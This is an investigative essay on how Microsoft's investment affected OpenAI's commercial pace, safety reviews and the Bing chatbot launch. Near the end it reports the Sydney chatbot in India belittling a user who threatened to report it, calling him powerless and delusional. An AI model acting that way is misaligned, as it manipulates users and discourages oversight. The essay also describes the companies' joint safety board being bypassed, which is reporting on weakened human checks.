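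But Microsoft may have been hoping Altman would be eager. According to the same filing, Microsoft's board had approved $2 billion in 2019, and the company chose to start with $1 billion, hoping the smaller sum would "press OpenAI to commercialize". The quoted words seem to come from a Microsoft document, though Musk's lawyers wrote the rest of the sentence and wanted the decision to sound calculated. If the lawyers are right, Microsoft deliberately kept OpenAI short of money so that it would have to come back for more with something to sell. In that case, OpenAI's dependence on funding was partly Microsoft's design, and Altman's email is weaker evidence that he would have been in the same hurry with another investor.

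### The $100 million target

In 2022, the goal people at OpenAI cited most was $100 million in revenue, according to GeekWire's report on the deposition transcript of Mira Murati, then OpenAI's vice president of applied AI and partnerships. Altman had told employees that Nadella and Scott said OpenAI needed to reach it to justify Microsoft's next investment, which might be as much as $10 billion. Murati testified that Altman told her the goal was important "to receive Microsoft's continued investments".

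If Nadella and Scott did say this, they pressed OpenAI directly by tying money to a revenue figure. But Murati was relaying Altman's account of what they said. Musk's lawyers left out that this was Altman's account and wrote in their filing that Microsoft "told Altman" OpenAI needed the revenue. No published message from Nadella or Scott mentions the figure.

Murati's account of what Altman told her is credible, because she wrote the notes at the time, testified under oath, and had no obvious reason to invent a sales target. Altman's account of Microsoft's demand is less reliable. Murati also testified that he once falsely told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip a safety review (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). He also had a motive to exaggerate the demand, since a chief executive who wants a research laboratory to care about sales may find it easier to blame the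 investor.

The story would still have been risky to make up, because Murati was in charge of partnerships and Scott worked closely with OpenAI, so either of them could have exposed it in one conversation. Nadella or Scott may have said that $100 million in revenue would make the investment easier to defend inside Microsoft, and Altman may have passed this on to his staff as a condition. This is a guess, but it fits both the word "justify" and what Murati says she heard.

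OpenAI's employees would have felt much the same pressure either way, because they believed the company's next funding round depended on the number. OpenAI expanded the team that took products to market and built up its business with large companies. Three years earlier, Brockman had presented the Microsoft deal as a way to avoid this kind of work.

In February 2023, Scott said in Stratechery's *New Bing, and an Interview with Kevin Scott and Sam Altman* that the last thing anyone should want was for a team like OpenAI's to be "distracted by building an enterprise salesforce". He added that OpenAI was independent and could build one if it liked. His remark about the salesforce seems inconsistent with the claim that he had demanded $100 million in sales a year earlier. But he was promoting a joint product alongside Altman, and was unlikely to bring up an old argument about revenue.

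It is unclear whether OpenAI reached the target. Fortune saw documents in January 2023 that showed how unprofitable the business was, but a company can have large sales and still lose money. By then, ChatGPT's popularity had given Microsoft a better reason to invest than OpenAI's sales.

The $100 million revenue target is good evidence that the partnership made OpenAI more commercial, but weaker evidence that it sped up launches. OpenAI could have pursued the target by selling more access to models it had already released, and nothing in Murati's account suggests that Microsoft asked for a particular product or release date.

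### What Microsoft stood to gain

Nadella was already worried about depending on OpenAI. In April 2022, as Microsoft prepared to invest the $10 billion, he wrote in an internal email that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft, GeekWire reported from the trial. In the early 1980s, IBM let Microsoft, then a small company, supply the operating system for its personal computer, and the operating system turned out to be the better business. Nadella feared that Microsoft would now supply the computers while OpenAI owned the valuable software.

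Nadella testified that investing was a "one-way door". Microsoft could not afford to build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for itself, so its own AI teams had to go without one. The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become ‘the next IBM.’* concludes from the email that he was thinking about Microsoft's survival rather than safe AI. That is probably right, but it does not show that he wanted OpenAI to hurry, because a company that fears its supplier will outgrow it mainly wants rights to the supplier's technology.

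Microsoft got those rights in the 2023 agreement, along with permission to place 20 engineers at OpenAI. Nadella acknowledged in court that one in ten engineers there would then be a Microsoft employee (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). The IBM email gives some reason to doubt the story of the $100 million target, because an OpenAI with its own strong sales business was more likely to become the next Microsoft. But Microsoft also profited from OpenAI's sales, because it shared in the revenue and rented OpenAI the computers.

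Musk's lawyers made more of a memo that Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, sent to its board in January 2023. The memo gave a return of $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion. Press reports called this a projection or a target, but it looks more like a ceiling. The limits on Microsoft's profit that Musk's lawyers listed in their filing add up to exactly that sum:

| Investment | Amount | Limit, as a multiple | Most Microsoft could receive |
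|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $1 billion | 20 | $20 billion |
| 2021 | $2 billion | 6 | $12 billion |
| 2023 | $10 billion | 6 | $60 billion |
| Total | $13 billion | | $92 billion |

Smith was therefore probably telling the board what the contracts allowed, not what he expected OpenAI to earn. When Molo said in court that $92 billion was "not bad", Nadella told him to write down zero, or a negative number, as well. He had a point, since a cap on profit doesn't guarantee that there will be any. Even so, Microsoft's directors approved the investment knowing that it could return seven times the amount invested.

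The ceiling was also due to rise by 20 percent a year from 2025, plus an adjustment for inflation, until OpenAI had paid it. Leaving inflation aside, it would go from $92 billion to $110 billion after one increase and more than double, to $191 billion, after four.

This gave Microsoft a reason to be patient. If it could earn 10 percent a year on other investments, the right to collect $110 billion in a year's time would be worth about $100 billion today, more than $92 billion collected now. Microsoft therefore gained by waiting, as long as it expected OpenAI to be able to pay eventually.

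OpenAI had the opposite incentive, at least in theory. The nonprofit was entitled to whatever profit remained after investors had received their limits, so every increase in those limits meant that investors would receive more before the nonprofit got its share. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, made this point to the jury. OpenAI could protect the nonprofit's share only by earning enough to pay the investors off early.

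In practice the clause could not have done this, because no launch schedule would have let OpenAI keep up with the increases. The first increase alone would raise the limit on what Microsoft could collect by about $18 billion. According to Musk's lawyers, Microsoft was to receive 49 percent of OpenAI's profits, so OpenAI would have needed about $38 billion of profit in a single year to cancel that increase. Its entire revenue in 2025 was a little over $20 billion. The clause also cannot explain anything OpenAI did in 2022, because the companies agreed to it only in January 2023. They removed the limits when OpenAI restructured in October 2025.

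The terms mattered more for who would get the profits. Schizer calculated that OpenAI would have to make $275 billion before all the investors reached their profit limits, and that the nonprofit would receive only about $6 billion of it, roughly a fifteenth of Microsoft's share. This split is strong evidence of how commercial OpenAI had become by 2023.

Microsoft's cloud business gave it a better reason to want quick launches, as Hood had foreseen in 2019. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in revenue, about 11 percent of Microsoft's total, in the quarter that ended on 30 September 2026. Microsoft could collect this kind of money from a popular OpenAI product even before OpenAI made a profit.

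### The decision to release ChatGPT

OpenAI nearly did not release ChatGPT. In the autumn of 2022, Altman and his colleagues shelved the chatbot to work on tools for particular fields, according to a Forbes article quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025). Those tools failed to catch on inside the company, while Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone could download, was drawing huge attention to AI. In November, OpenAI decided to release the chatbot after all.

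OpenAI's executives spent a whole meeting on whether to release ChatGPT. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, later told CNBC that this was unusual because Altman liked to move quickly between topics. Some doubted that the release was right or worth the effort, since OpenAI was short of computing power and saw itself as a maker of tools for developers and businesses. Altman favored "just trying it", according to OODA Loop's summary of the interview.

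In mid-November 2022, an executive told OpenAI staff to have a chatbot ready in two weeks. This confused some of them, because they had spent the year preparing GPT-4, which was nearly finished, and OpenAI planned to release it in early 2023 with a few chatbots for trying it out. Kevin Roose of the New York Times (reprinted in Khaleej Times) gives two reasons for the change of plan, citing people with knowledge of OpenAI. Some executives worried that rivals would upstage them by releasing chatbots before GPT-4 came out. They also thought that users' reactions to an older model would help them improve the new one. The staff updated an unreleased chatbot built on an improved version of GPT-3 and released it 13 days after the order.

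This launch was hasty, and the best account of it attributes the haste to fear of competitors. OpenAI's leaders had shown the same fear at other times in 2022. In text messages that Heath reproduces, Sutskever complained that OpenAI was not releasing enough openly "to really hurt stability", meaning Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. Murati also wanted to get OpenAI's technology to more developers, but she objected to rushing a model out "in a couple of weeks at any cost" in response to claims that Stability was about to publish a similar one. Neither mentioned Microsoft in the published exchange.

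It seems unlikely that the $100 million target was behind the launch. ChatGPT was free, and each conversation cost OpenAI a few cents in computing, so it was a poor way to raise annual revenue in the last weeks of the year. OpenAI may instead have hoped to impress Microsoft while the two were negotiating, but its staff do not seem to have expected ChatGPT to attract much attention. Over drinks the night before, Brockman predicted "no more than one tweet thread with 5k likes", according to a New York Times article quoted by the blog New Savanna (2023). Employees bet on how many people would use it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, according to an account quoted by Willison (2023), but a million people signed up within five days.

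OpenAI's conduct supports its claim that ChatGPT's popularity was a surprise. The company had so little computing power ready that engineers had to take it from other projects once the public started using ChatGPT.

An unpublished book that Nadella was writing with a co-author in 2023 describes a dinner at Bill Gates's house on 24 August 2022. According to the draft, Altman used the dinner to demonstrate a forthcoming ChatGPT powered by GPT-4 to Nadella, Scott and a few researchers. Nadella and his co-author must have added the name "ChatGPT" afterwards, because OpenAI was still calling its chatbot "Chat with GPT-3.5" in mid-November. The chatbot that OpenAI released also ran on GPT-3.5. The dinner shows that Microsoft's leaders had seen what GPT-4 could do three months before the launch, but not that they knew OpenAI would release a chatbot based on the older model first.

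Microsoft was also preparing its own chatbot for Bing, so it had little to gain from OpenAI releasing one first. Thurrott's *Report Details Internal Conflicts Over Microsoft’s AI Push*, which summarizes Wall Street Journal reporting, mentions dissent inside Microsoft about both ChatGPT and Bing. No published account of the decision to launch ChatGPT describes Microsoft asking for it. An unreported request is possible, but OpenAI's executives had enough reasons of their own to launch.

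### The board finds out on Twitter

Some of OpenAI's directors heard about ChatGPT when the public did. Toner said in a 2024 podcast that "we learned about ChatGPT on Twitter" (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). She and McCauley later testified that they had received no notice and had come across screenshots on social media. McCauley found it "extremely concerning" that a major release could happen this way. Toner was not surprised, because she was used to the board being poorly informed, but she thought it showed that OpenAI's way of making important decisions was inadequate. Altman and Brockman were also directors, so the uninformed directors were the outside members.

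In a filing that GeekWire cites, Altman defended himself by saying that ChatGPT was only a "research preview". He said the idea of a chat product had come up in discussions with the directors for months, but admitted that he had probably never emailed them about ChatGPT.

The label fairly described what OpenAI thought it was doing. Altman told the public on launch day that it was an early demo with many limitations. McCauley's phrase "major release" partly reflects hindsight, since nobody at OpenAI seems to have expected a major one. But the label does not excuse not telling the directors beforehand. Their job was to judge whether OpenAI's decisions served its mission. The executives had found the question of whether to release it important enough to spend a meeting on, and some had doubted that the release was right. Altman could have emailed the directors in a few minutes. Discussing a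 chat product in general would also not have told them that one was about to go public.

The nonprofit board was a safety check, and OpenAI's management bypassed it, perhaps without much thought. Many other employees, including some in safety roles, did not notice the launch either. Microsoft had no evident part in this, which suggests that the partnership was not responsible for every weakened check at OpenAI.

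### Nadella asks about subscriptions

Microsoft's interest in revenue is much easier to see after ChatGPT's success. In mid-January 2023, shortly before the companies announced the $10 billion investment, Nadella texted Altman to ask when OpenAI would start charging for ChatGPT. Altman answered that he hoped to be ready by the end of the month but could be flexible. He wrote that the only real reason to rush was that OpenAI was "just so out of capacity" and giving users a bad experience, then asked whether Nadella had a preference.

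Nadella said he would think about it, but that "overall getting this in place sooner is best", according to Gizmodo's *Document Disclosures Reveal Microsoft’s Influence as OpenAI Became a Revenue-Crazed Behemoth*. Two weeks later he asked how many subscribers OpenAI had added. It had none yet, and Altman said legal issues had delayed charging. He added that ChatGPT had reached its limit of 6 million daily users and turned away 50 million people who wanted to sign up. The subscription went on sale on 1 February.

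These messages are in Nadella's own words, unlike the $100 million target. GeekWire describes them as Microsoft pushing OpenAI to make money from ChatGPT, and Musk's lawyers wrote that Nadella "persistently checked" on its progress. Both descriptions seem too strong, since Nadella asked two questions in two weeks. He raised the subject, but OpenAI already had a plan and a launch date, and he stated a preference only after Altman invited one. OpenAI then launched slightly later than planned, so his preference does not seem to have brought the date forward.

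Altman's question to Nadella is more revealing than the answer, because Altman ran an independent company and still offered to change the date it would start charging for its own product to suit his investor. He may have just been polite, but Microsoft was about to commit $10 billion, and he would probably have agreed if Nadella had asked him to wait until March. Nadella had a chance to slow OpenAI's commercialization in this exchange, and he chose to encourage it.

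Altman's own reason for hurrying is believable. Roose estimated that ChatGPT was costing OpenAI millions of dollars a week, and a subscription would help cover that. About 417,000 subscribers, only 7 percent of the people already using ChatGPT every day, would bring in $100 million a year at $20 a month each. OpenAI's staff had been trying to bring in that same amount in 2022.

The shortage of capacity was partly connected to the partnership, however. The 2019 agreement required OpenAI to get its cloud computing from Microsoft, so when ChatGPT ran short of capacity, OpenAI could not turn to Amazon or Google for more. Those companies might also have lacked enough spare chips for 50 million extra users.

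## What do Nadella's statements show about the race with Google?

When Nadella told Altman in January 2023 that charging for ChatGPT "sooner is best", Microsoft was about three weeks from launching a new search engine to take users from Google. Fear of Google was also a major reason Microsoft had invested in OpenAI. If Nadella passed that fear on to OpenAI, the partnership could have sped up its launches even without setting a target or deadline.

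### Why Microsoft invested in 2019

On 12 June 2019, a month before the first deal, Kevin Scott explained to Nadella and Bill Gates why he had changed his mind about AI laboratories. In *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Scott, 2019), he said he had been highly dismissive of OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain while they competed to build the best game-playing software. He now called that a mistake, because the laboratories had since used the same computing systems to build language models that Microsoft could not easily copy. When he looked into the gap between Microsoft and Google, he became "very, very worried".

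Scott's main example was BERT, a language model that Google had published in 2018. Its large version had 340 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Microsoft knew the design but took about six months to train a copy because its computing systems were inadequate. Google had already had BERT for at least six months before that, which gave it a year's head start in putting the model into products and building bigger ones. Scott saw the results in Google Search, where one measure of how well it answered questions had risen by 10 percentage points, and in Gmail, where the suggestions for finishing a sentence were getting "scarily good". He thought Microsoft was several years behind in the scale of its machine learning.

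Nadella replied the same day and copied in Amy Hood. He wrote that the email explained "why I want us to do this" and why Microsoft would make sure its infrastructure staff delivered.

This is unusually good evidence of motive, since Nadella stated it privately and before the deal. The emails came out in the US Justice Department's antitrust case against Google, according to Engadget's *Microsoft's OpenAI partnership was born from Google envy*, so Musk's lawyers did not select them. However, much of the text is redacted, and the visible part does not mention any product that OpenAI might launch.

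That same month Scott and Hood asked Microsoft's board to approve the $1 billion. In their memo, which GeekWire read among the trial exhibits, Scott warned that Google had pulled ahead and that Microsoft was "scrambling to replicate" its results. He argued that building a comparable program without OpenAI would be slow and risky because Microsoft lacked the experience and the people. He also wanted a "frontier AI workload" for Azure, meaning a customer whose demands would show Microsoft what kind of computers to build, as Google's own AI laboratories did for Google.

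In 2019, the race with Google gave Microsoft a reason to want bigger models from OpenAI soon. Scott's case did not require OpenAI to sell anything, because Microsoft would still have learned how to build the computers if OpenAI had trained enormous models on Azure and released none of them.

### The launch of the new Bing

Three years later, Nadella wanted a product. He first saw OpenAI's next model in the summer of 2022 and asked it to translate the Persian poet Rumi into Urdu. The result convinced him that the model would be a "game-changer" for search. His plan to use it against Google therefore predates ChatGPT and the public excitement that winter.

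Microsoft presented the new Bing on 7 February 2023 at its headquarters in Redmond, with Altman on stage. "The race starts today," Nadella told reporters (Platformer, 2023). He added that Microsoft was going to move fast (Goldman, 2023, *The 'Race Starts Today' in Search as Microsoft Reveals New OpenAI-Powered Bing*). In a Wall Street Journal interview quoted by the blogger John Gruber (2023), he also spoke of a new race and said he was excited that users would finally have a choice.

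His best-known remark came a few hours after the event, in The Verge's interview *Microsoft thinks AI can beat Google at search*. Nilay Patel asked whether attacking Google's most important product would spoil a fairly calm period between the two companies. Nadella first praised Google and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. He then called Google the "800-pound gorilla" of search and said he hoped Microsoft's innovation would make it come out and show that it could dance. "I want people to know that we made them dance," he said.

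Nadella's remark is a challenger's boast, and it sounds friendlier in context than when quoted alone. He had competed with Google in search for 20 years and was enjoying himself. But he was also inviting a much larger company to speed up. The merge-and-assist clause was meant to prevent a race near AGI, not competition in search, but OpenAI's largest investor was now publicly hoping for a race.

Nadella also made a safety argument for launching early. He said at the event that AI had to develop "with human preferences and societal norms" and that nobody could do that in a lab (O'Brien, 2023, *Microsoft CEO says it's important for AI to have 'human preferences'*). OpenAI had made a similar argument for its API in 2020, so it did not get the idea from Nadella's speech.

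### What one point of search was worth

On the day Microsoft launched the new Bing and Edge, its finance staff explained the appeal of search advertising to investors in the *New AI-powered Bing and Edge Conference Call* (2023). Advertisers had spent more than $500 billion on digital advertising in 2022, about 40 percent of it on search, so each percentage point of the search market was worth about $2 billion a year. Microsoft's entire advertising business, including LinkedIn's, had brought in nearly $18 billion over the previous 12 months. Gaining one point would increase that revenue by about a ninth.

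Google handled 93 percent of the world's searches, so it had very little left to gain and would pay far more than Microsoft to add chatbot answers, which cost more to produce than a page of links. An analyst on the call mentioned a couple of cents per query and 10 billion queries a day. At two cents, giving chatbot answers to one percent of those searches would cost about $730 million a year, which would still leave Microsoft a good profit on $2 billion of new revenue. Doing the same for all of Google's searches would cost Google about $68 billion a year to keep customers it already had. The real costs would be far lower, since many searches don't need a chatbot, but Google would still pay more than Microsoft for less new revenue.

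Nadella was delighted by this. He told Patel that every new user meant extra profit for Microsoft, while "someone else has to play to protect it all".

Patel also asked whether a small market share let Microsoft take legal and regulatory risks that Google could not. Nadella said he did not see it that way. On the investors' call, Hood came closer to agreeing when she said that a company with a small share could keep experimenting, learn with its users and ship new features quickly. She was talking about innovation, but a small share also limits the damage from mistakes, because a bad answer from Bing would reach fewer people than one from Google and put less revenue at risk. Microsoft therefore had good commercial reasons to launch OpenAI's models quickly, and weaker reasons to wait until they were reliable.

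### Google responds

Google had started to hurry before Nadella challenged it. After ChatGPT came out, Google issued a "code red" about launching AI products and proposed a "green lane" to shorten its reviews of possible harms, according to New York Times reporting relayed by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023). The New York Times' *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023) describes how Pichai changed the whole company's agenda in nine days that December. He wanted a set of AI products immediately, and Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, had to persuade the executives who reviewed risky technology to give up their usual caution.

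Until then, Google had been more patient. It announced a chatbot called Meena in 2020 but judged it too risky to release, according to *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, a New York Times article from April 2023 available at Communications Today. Google had comparable technology and faced the same market as OpenAI but still waited, which is evidence that competition alone doesn't explain OpenAI's speed. But Google also had a very profitable search business to protect, which may have contributed to its patience as much as concern for safety did.

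Pichai announced Bard, Google's answer to ChatGPT, on 6 February 2023, the day before Microsoft's event. He opened it only to selected testers at first. Tercek recounts in *The AI Arms Race intensifies the bizarre dynamics* that Bard gave a wrong answer in a demonstration, and that Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

In March, two Google reviewers recommended blocking Bard's release. People who spoke to the Times said Jen Gennai, who led the responsible innovation group, removed the recommendation and played down the risks. Gennai replied that the reviewers were not supposed to say whether Bard should go ahead, because it was an experiment, and that she had corrected mistakes and listed further risks. Google released Bard to some users on 21 March.

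Nadella's claim to have made Google dance gives Microsoft too much credit, because the main trigger for the race was ChatGPT, which OpenAI had launched for its own reasons. Microsoft did add to the pressure on Google later. Tercek writes that in April the Times reported panic inside Google because Samsung was threatening to make Bing its default search engine.

The evidence that Google's response then hurried OpenAI is weaker. OpenAI's next big launch was GPT-4 in March 2023, but by November 2022, before Google declared its code red, OpenAI already planned to release it early the next year. Bard may have influenced later releases, but no published message shows that OpenAI brought one forward because of it. OpenAI's leaders were also worried about rival chatbots before they launched ChatGPT. If fear of each other did later make Google and OpenAI move faster, OpenAI did at least as much as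 Microsoft to start that race.

### Haste inside Microsoft

Microsoft was already in a hurry before ChatGPT came out. In October 2022, it reorganized its ethics and society team, which helped product designers apply the company's AI principles. The reorganization left the team with about seven members, down from a peak of about 30 in 2020, according to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*.

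Platformer obtained a recording of the meeting that followed. John Montgomery, a vice president for AI, told the team that the pressure from Scott and Nadella was "very very high" to take OpenAI's latest models, and the ones after them, and "move them into customers hands at a very high speed". He gave this as the reason for moving most of the team elsewhere. When an employee asked him to reconsider, he refused because the pressures had not changed.

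Montgomery was defending an unpopular decision when he described his superiors' wishes, and he may have found it convenient to blame them. But the Times also reported that Nadella had decided over the summer that the technology was ready and had pushed every product team to adopt it. The two accounts support each other, and Montgomery spoke weeks before ChatGPT caused any panic at Google.

He also assured the staff that their team was not going away, but Microsoft eliminated it on 6 March 2023. The company was laying off 10,000 people at the time, so saving money may have been part of the reason.

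One of the team's last projects was about Bing Image Creator, which used OpenAI's image generator DALL-E. The team found that a prompt with just an artist's name and a medium could produce pictures almost impossible to tell from the artist's own. It suggested blocking the names of living artists and setting up a marketplace for their work. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither before launching the tool in several test countries. Microsoft said it had modified the tool before launch to address the team's concerns.

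Around May 2022, Microsoft's ethicists and other employees warned in writing that the technology behind a planned chatbot could spread disinformation and weaken critical thinking, according to the Times. Five current and former employees said the company applied its responsible AI rules inconsistently. Three people involved in the Bing project said Microsoft's ethics experts could not find out what data OpenAI had used to build the model. This last complaint suggests that Microsoft was willing to launch OpenAI's technology before some of its own reviewers had the information they wanted.

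In March 2023, after the Bing launch, Microsoft executive Sam Schillace emailed colleagues that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" at that moment to worry about things they could fix later. He believed that whoever launched first, sometimes by only a few weeks, would win in the long run. One executive's email doesn't prove what company policy was, but he is unlikely to have written it if Microsoft's leaders had been urging patience.

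Microsoft disputed the suggestion that it had stopped caring about ethics. Natasha Crampton, its chief responsible AI officer, told the Times that six years of earlier work allowed it to "move nimbly and thoughtfully". She said experts from across the company had worked on Bing, key people did have access to the training data, and hundreds of employees still worked on AI ethics. Microsoft told Platformer that it had increased the number of people responsible for applying its AI principles over those six years.

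Both sides may be right about the staffing, because Microsoft could have had more people working on responsible AI overall and still lost the team that applied its principles to product design. Former members valued that team because product staff often did not know how to apply the central office's rules. Staff numbers are also irrelevant to Montgomery's account of what Nadella and Scott wanted.

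### What Nadella said later

The new Bing did little damage to Google. By October 2023, it was still a "bit player" in search (Fortune, 2023). Before the end of that year, Nadella described his challenge to Google as "exuberance" (The Decoder, *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he overhyped Bing chat for search*, 2023).

Nadella testified in May 2026 that the partnership had a "clear commercial element from the outset", according to People Matters, which relays CNBC's courtroom reporting. Quartz reports that Microsoft discounted OpenAI's early computing because it expected promotional benefits in return. The 2016 draft terms support his account. His testimony also helped the defence argue that Musk had sued too late.

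Nadella was proud that Microsoft had backed OpenAI when "no one else was willing". This is an exaggeration, since OpenAI already had other, much smaller investors. He told the jury that the investment worked out well "because we took the risk", and that a larger pie benefited the nonprofit too, according to eNCA's *Microsoft boss 'proud' of profit-making OpenAI investment*. Under cross-examination, he could not name any grants or research the nonprofit had produced, GeekWire reported.

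Nadella used the risk to justify Microsoft's reward, but the risk he described also gave the company a reason to be impatient. He had called the investment a "one-way door", and an investor who cannot back out has more reason to worry about how soon the money will produce something useful. His testimony does not show whether he acted on that worry.

By September 2026 Nadella sounded very different. After Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development, Nadella backed deliberate pacing and stronger safeguards, according to Free Press Journal's *If The AI We Build Is Not Helping Humanity*. Compton's *Microsoft CEO says superintelligence must remain 'under human control'* (2026) reports that he also said advanced AI must stay under human control. In a memo to staff on 14 September, described in *微软CEO纳德拉发布警告* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家, he compared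 pacing to the research and testing a company does before releasing a product. He wanted more testing by outsiders and told staff to take as much time as the rising risks required, saying Microsoft would otherwise lose its permission to operate. A month later he proposed an emergency brake for AI models running inside companies, according to Constantin's *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (2026).

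In 2023, by contrast, Nadella had argued that some of the necessary learning could only happen in the real world. He may have changed his mind, sensibly, because the models had become more dangerous. His new position was also easier to take by then, since Altman too supported outside monitoring and slower deployment where safety required it. The memo is good evidence of Nadella's views in 2026 but very weak evidence of what he wanted from OpenAI four years earlier.

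### Did Microsoft's hurry reach OpenAI?

The people Nadella is known to have hurried worked for Microsoft. Montgomery was talking to Microsoft's ethics team, and Nadella pushed Microsoft's product teams to adopt AI. Microsoft could move quickly without making OpenAI do the same, because its licence let it build products on OpenAI's models before OpenAI released them. The new Bing ran on GPT-4, the model Altman had demonstrated to Nadella the previous August. Microsoft was hastier than OpenAI with that model, since members of the public were using it through Bing about five weeks before OpenAI launched it under its own name.

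Still, Nadella had an interest in OpenAI's schedule. Montgomery had mentioned successors to the current models, which Microsoft could not offer customers until OpenAI finished them. Nadella testified that Microsoft was "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI" by leaving much of the core development to it, GeekWire reported. This dependency gave him a motive to press for new models. It also weakened his bargaining position because, although he could make OpenAI's next investment harder to get, he had no comparable supplier to turn to if Altman refused to be rushed.

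It is not clear that Altman would have refused. According to O'Brien, he said at the Bing launch that one reason for the partnership was to get OpenAI's technology "into the hands of millions of people". He was helping to promote Microsoft's product that day, but he had already brought ChatGPT to millions of people two months earlier, without Bing. To show that the race with Google changed OpenAI's decisions, critics would need to find an occasion when OpenAI wanted to wait and Microsoft persuaded it not to. Neither Nadella's public statements nor his published messages to Altman about ChatGPT describe one.

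## What went wrong with the Bing chatbot, and who was responsible?

OpenAI's staff urged Microsoft to go slowly with the new Bing, but Microsoft launched it anyway, with embarrassing results. This is the closest example of Microsoft pushing OpenAI to release faster, though Microsoft was hurrying its own product and nothing suggests that OpenAI changed its own release dates. The episode is more relevant to the companies' safety checks, because Microsoft had already bypassed their joint review panel, the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), during a test in India.

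### How the Deployment Safety Board worked

Microsoft and OpenAI set up the DSB's procedures in 2021, when no law required them to. Microsoft (2023) described the procedures in a paper for the British government's AI Safety Summit.

The companies first agreed on capability thresholds, levels of ability that would trigger a review. The DSB had to review any model that reached one before its first release or before either company built it into a product. Staff then documented in detail how they had looked for, measured and reduced the model's risks. These records could include results from outside evaluators and from red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The DSB also examined what the model could do, which its developers may not fully know when they finish training it.

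Microsoft then reviewed the finished product by itself. This second step made sense because a product can have filters and other safeguards that the bare model lacks. But by Microsoft's account, OpenAI had a say only over the model, not the chatbot that Microsoft built with it.

Microsoft did not name the DSB's members or explain how they reached decisions. Since it was a joint panel, its members presumably all came from the two companies, both of which stood to gain from a release.

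It is also unclear whether the DSB could stop a release. It did sometimes withhold approval. Altman told OpenAI's directors that the DSB had approved three GPT-4 features, when it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarizes an extract from a book by the journalist Keach Hagey. But Daniel Kokotajlo, who joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022, told the New York Times, in a report carried by the NZ Herald, that the company's safety procedures, including the DSB, rarely seemed to slow anything down.

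A refusal would have been hard to enforce against Microsoft. Since 2021, Microsoft's licence had covered every model OpenAI developed, short of AGI. A few Microsoft teams also had the models' code and weights, the numbers a model learns in training, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed by the Lokmat Times. OpenAI therefore could not simply withhold a model from Microsoft until the DSB was satisfied. It had to rely on Microsoft to respect the agreement, or be willing to quarrel with its largest investor.

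The DSB may also have been less formal in 2022 than Microsoft later made it sound. In 2024, Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw said that "a predecessor to the safety board" had approved the company's first GPT-4 product. But Microsoft had written in its summit paper that the DSB's process dated from 2021 and that it had used this process for GPT-4. Both statements can be true if the companies started reviewing models before they gave the panel its final name and shape. A review that was still taking shape would have been easier for staff to overlook.

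### The chatbot in India

Microsoft's chatbot was older than GPT-4. The company told Semafor that in late 2020 it had started testing a chat feature in India that was based on earlier models. The feature's code name was Sydney. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, said Sydney had been running in several markets for a year before the public launch. Digital Trends reports tests in India and Indonesia between November 2022 and January 2023.

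On 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT came out, a user in India complained on Microsoft's support forum that the chatbot, Sydney, was misbehaving. According to *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023), the user had compared Sydney to a robot named Sofia, and Sydney "became rude". When the user threatened to report it, the chatbot replied that nobody would listen and that the user was alone and powerless. When the user mentioned sharing screenshots, it called the idea futile and the user delusional or paranoid. Willison (2023) quotes a passage in which it also wrote that it did not need or want the user's feedback.

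The user had provoked the chatbot to some extent. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* (2023) notes that the user swore at it and threatened to expose it. But people swear at software, and a search engine should be able to cope with an irritated customer. Another user wrote on the forum that Microsoft should either remove the bot or fix it completely. The customer service representative who answered didn't seem to understand the complaint, and asked whether the problem involved Bing.

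The post is very probably genuine, although Fortune could not confirm that the replies were authentic. They closely resemble those that journalists received the following February, and a hoaxer would have had to guess the chatbot's peculiar manner months in advance. Gary Marcus, an AI expert who often criticizes the industry, at first thought the post was a hoax because he could hardly believe that Microsoft had known about such behaviour in November and launched the chatbot anyway.

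Microsoft's managers seem to have missed the complaint. Parakhin wrote in February 2023 that there had been "literally zero negative feedback of this type", then acknowledged that his team had overlooked some cases. His mistake looks more like carelessness than a cover-up, since the complaint had been on Microsoft's own website for almost 11 weeks before the launch. It was still a serious failure, because a company tests a product on the public to find out what goes wrong.

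### The missing approval

In June 2024, Kokotajlo made a more serious allegation about the India test. He said some OpenAI employees believed the version of Bing that Microsoft was quietly testing there contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Colleagues had told him that Microsoft did not get the DSB's approval first.

Other accounts differ on which model it was. Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception*, which relays a later Wall Street Journal article, identifies it as GPT-4, as does the summary of Hagey's book. Farrow and Marantz call it an early version of ChatGPT in the New Yorker, though they may have been using the name loosely for any chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. The difference matters because only a model that reached a capability threshold needed a review. GPT-4 was OpenAI's most capable model, and the DSB did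 review it at some point. ChatGPT ran on an improved version of GPT-3, which OpenAI had been selling since 2020, so the case for a new review would have been weaker.

Shaw at first denied Kokotajlo's story, telling the Times that the India tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model and that Microsoft had first released GPT-4 technology in early 2023. Microsoft later withdrew this denial and acknowledged that Bing had tried an early version of GPT-4 on some users before the DSB reviewed it. Kokotajlo had only heard about the breach from others, but he seems to have been right.

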